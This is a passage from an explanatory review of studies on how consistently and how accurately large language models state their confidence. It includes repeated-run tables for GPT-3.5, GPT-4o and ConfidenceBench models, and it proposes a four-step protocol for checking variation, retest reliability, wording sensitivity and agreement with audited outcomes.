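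Two larger questionnaire studies suggest that combined scores repeat much better than individual replies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.965 between runs, measured at the level of whole models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models saw three statements twice with identical prompts. Their replies matched exactly in 70.5% of the valid pairs, but the correlation was only 0.55. When the researchers averaged each model's replies to 35 other repeated statements, the correlation between the two averages was 0.915. The 0.55 is more relevant to someone relying on a single reply.

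### The same confidence question, six times

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, come closest to fully testing both repeatability and accuracy. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions that required reasoning about known facts, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o all of them in six rounds with identical prompts. Both models are now old, but few studies of newer ones have repeated so many questions.

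| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence in each round | 94% | 93% to 94% |
| Share right in each round | 35% | 63% to 65% |
| Spread of confidence across questions (standard deviation) | 4.5 points | 5.3 to 5.9 points |
| Slope from one round's confidence to the next | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of confidence with being right | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Each model's average confidence hardly changed over six rounds, even though GPT-3.5 was about 59 points overconfident and was right less often than a coin toss would have been. The slopes, which describe individual questions, are close to retest correlations because each model's confidence figures were about equally spread out in every round. They show that GPT-4o's confidence was fairly reliable and GPT-3.5's was less so. Measured in points, both models were steady, as the difference between two rounds had a standard deviation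 of about 4 points for GPT-3.5 and 3 to 4 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5's coefficient was low largely because its confidence varied little between questions.

With these reliabilities, the square-root limit would allow correlations with correctness of about 0.77 and 0.92. The observed correlations were only 0.12 and 0.27, and removing all the random error would raise them to only about 0.15 and 0.29, so inconsistency was a small part of what was wrong with either model's confidence. These estimates are approximate because some answers changed between rounds, but GPT-3.5 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 88% of the questions and GPT-4o on 92%.

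ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) report whole-run scores for newer models in *ConfidenceBench*. They wrote 200 four-option questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place, such as one about the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered the questions three times at a temperature of 1. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

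| Model | Average Brier score | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 0.006 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 0.021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 0.017 |

Claude Sonnet 4's score was among those that varied least between runs, but its average was the second worst. GPT-5 Nano's score varied the most of all 15 models, yet its worst runs were probably still much better than Sonnet 4's best. The standard deviations are rough because they come from only three runs, though the gap between these two models is large.

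A model's total score can stay the same across runs even when many of its individual answers change between right and wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 149 of the 200 questions right on every run, but not necessarily the same 149. *Diagnosing Rare Genetic Diseases From Facial Images Using Visual Prompting* cautions that the same could be true of its own three runs, in which overall accuracy barely changed. Stated confidence in that study was only weakly related to correct diagnoses, so it was not useful even though accuracy was steady.

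### A combined protocol

Lin argues that researchers can't freely reorder the stages of validation, because each depends on the one before. Lin requires test-retest and parallel-forms checks for any model that people will use repeatedly, and recommends developing a prompt on one set of questions and testing it on another. For stated confidence, a sensible order is to check first that the figures vary, then repeat the identical prompt, then change the wording, and finally compare the figures with audited outcomes. The model version should stay fixed throughout, and the answers should stay fixed while the confidence question is repeated.

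The researcher checks for variation first because retesting a constant figure is meaningless. The researcher asks each question once, over a wide range of difficulty, and counts the replies with no readable figure, the distinct values and the share of replies that give the most common value. Karmakar and Chatterjee left a wording out of their averages if fewer than 80% of its replies contained a usable figure. A model fails this check if it often gives no figure or gives the same one for every question. If it gives the same figure for most questions but not all, the researcher can't judge it without knowing which answers were correct. Cacioli's validity screen has a similar purpose and also needs this information.

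Next, the researcher repeats the identical prompt in fresh conversations, at the temperature users will have. About 100 questions with five runs each would give a reasonably precise intraclass correlation. The model does poorly if its stated confidence often crosses the threshold at which users act, or varies from run to run by more than they could tolerate. A low intraclass correlation matters less if the confidence figures stay within a few points of each other, as GPT-3.5's did.

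Some researchers set fixed pass marks for this step. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of the Chinese nursing exam, calls a model's repeatability poor if fewer than 90% of its answers match on a second attempt. This pass mark is simple to apply, but it only measures whether answers match, and a model can repeat all its answers with very different confidence. For stated confidence, it makes more sense to base the limit on the consequences of a changed decision. A user who rereads doubtful answers can accept more changes than a hospital that sends doubtful scans to a second radiologist.

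The third step uses several wordings that real users might choose, each with its own repeats. Changes between wordings are treated as a fault in the model only when they are larger than the changes between identical runs. If a new wording moves 9% of answers across the threshold, as one did for DeepSeek, and repeating an identical prompt moves 8%, the wording explains little of the movement. If repeating the prompt moves only 1%, the stated confidence depends on how the user phrases the question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that larger models' confidence was more stable across such prompts, so a result for a small model may not apply to a larger one from the same family.

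The researcher compares confidence with outcomes only after that. People who can't see the confidence figures should check every answer marked wrong and a random sample of those marked right, and drop disputed questions for all models. The test also needs enough mistakes, and a model that is right 91% of the time would make 50 mistakes in about 550 questions. The researcher should score single confidence figures, which are what users see, separately from averages. Answer agreement should be calculated for the same answers.

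At this step, an AUROC near 0.5 is evidence that the model's stated confidence is not valid, and so is average confidence far above the model's accuracy. If agreement among repeated answers predicts correctness better, stated confidence may still be valid, but agreement is the better choice for anyone who can do the extra runs. If the overconfidence disappears when the researcher corrects the answer key, errors in the key caused it.

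The last step is to publish all four results together, for every model and wording tested. A claim that a model's confidence is trustworthy should lose credibility if the report omits one of these results or gives only the wording that worked best. For GPT-4o, Sun and colleagues report three of the four: a spread of 5 to 6 points between questions, about 30 points of overconfidence, and a retest slope of 0.84, which would look good on its own.
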